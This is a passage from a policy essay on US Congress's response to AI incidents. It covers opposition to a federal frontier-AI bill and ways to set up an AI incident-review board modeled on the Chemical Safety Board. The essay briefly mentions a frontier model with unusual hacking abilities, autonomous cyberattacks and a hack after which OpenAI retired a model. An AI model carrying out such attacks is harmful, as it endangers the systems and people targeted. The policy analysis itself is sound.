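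Opposition comes from more than one side. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One reason was that it would have overridden state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This provision gave people who want stronger regulation a reason to oppose the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought the provision would make it do more harm than good.

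Several events have also been credited with changing the mood in Washington. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual hacking abilities. In September three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people familiar with the talks said the senators were mainly responding to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of human extinction (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*). The same people considered the bill the only realistic chance of passing a safety law before the midterm elections, but none passed in time. The November bill for a cyber and AI review board followed a series of technology outages, and DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents.

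The hack has led to bills but not yet to an institution. One thing missing is a group like the families of the people who died near Washington. Those families organized the event outside the Capitol where senators announced their agreement on aircraft equipment, according to Funk. Hugging Face and the advocacy groups have pressed for answers about the hack, but senators can refuse a software company more easily than a grieving family.

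It is also too early to call the response a failure. Less than five months had passed between OpenAI's admission and early December. Congress created the CSB almost six years after Bhopal, following further explosions in Texas. If AI follows that pattern, the hack may be one of several incidents that lead to a board, or people may cite it as a warning after something worse happens.

### Courses between acting now and waiting

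Congress could create a small body by statute and add to its powers later, as governments did with the IAEA. The duty to preserve evidence and the right to demand it should come first, because a later law cannot recover deleted logs. These two provisions would also cost the government little.

A small staff could cover more of the AI industry than of most others. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The same reasoning applies to investigations. A board with the CSB's budget of $14 million would have nearly $3 million a year per lab, though it would have to compete with the labs for staff.

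A board that starts small may stay small. The CSB has never grown into another NTSB, and its supporters have had to fight just to keep it open. Congress could write the growth into law, for example through a fee on frontier developers that rises automatically when the board confirms more than a certain number of serious incidents in a year. This would give the board a reason to exaggerate the number, so someone else, such as the GAO, should check it.

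Another option is to draft legislation for the whole institution now and try to pass it after a crisis, when opposition is weaker. This costs almost nothing, and the FRONTIER Act shows how quickly a finished draft can become a bill. But the institution can't hire staff or collect evidence until the law passes. The draft also needs a sponsor after the crisis, and DHS's bill for a permanent Cyber Safety Review Board still had none a year after it was published.

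A standby law would avoid some of these problems. Congress could pass it now, with a list of events that would require the president to appoint a board within two weeks. The law would set aside money for the board and give it subpoena power from the first day. Developers would have to start keeping records as soon as the law passed. The Kemeny Commission did not get subpoena power until weeks after the accident, but the damaged reactor was still there to examine. An AI developer could have retired the model by then, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack.
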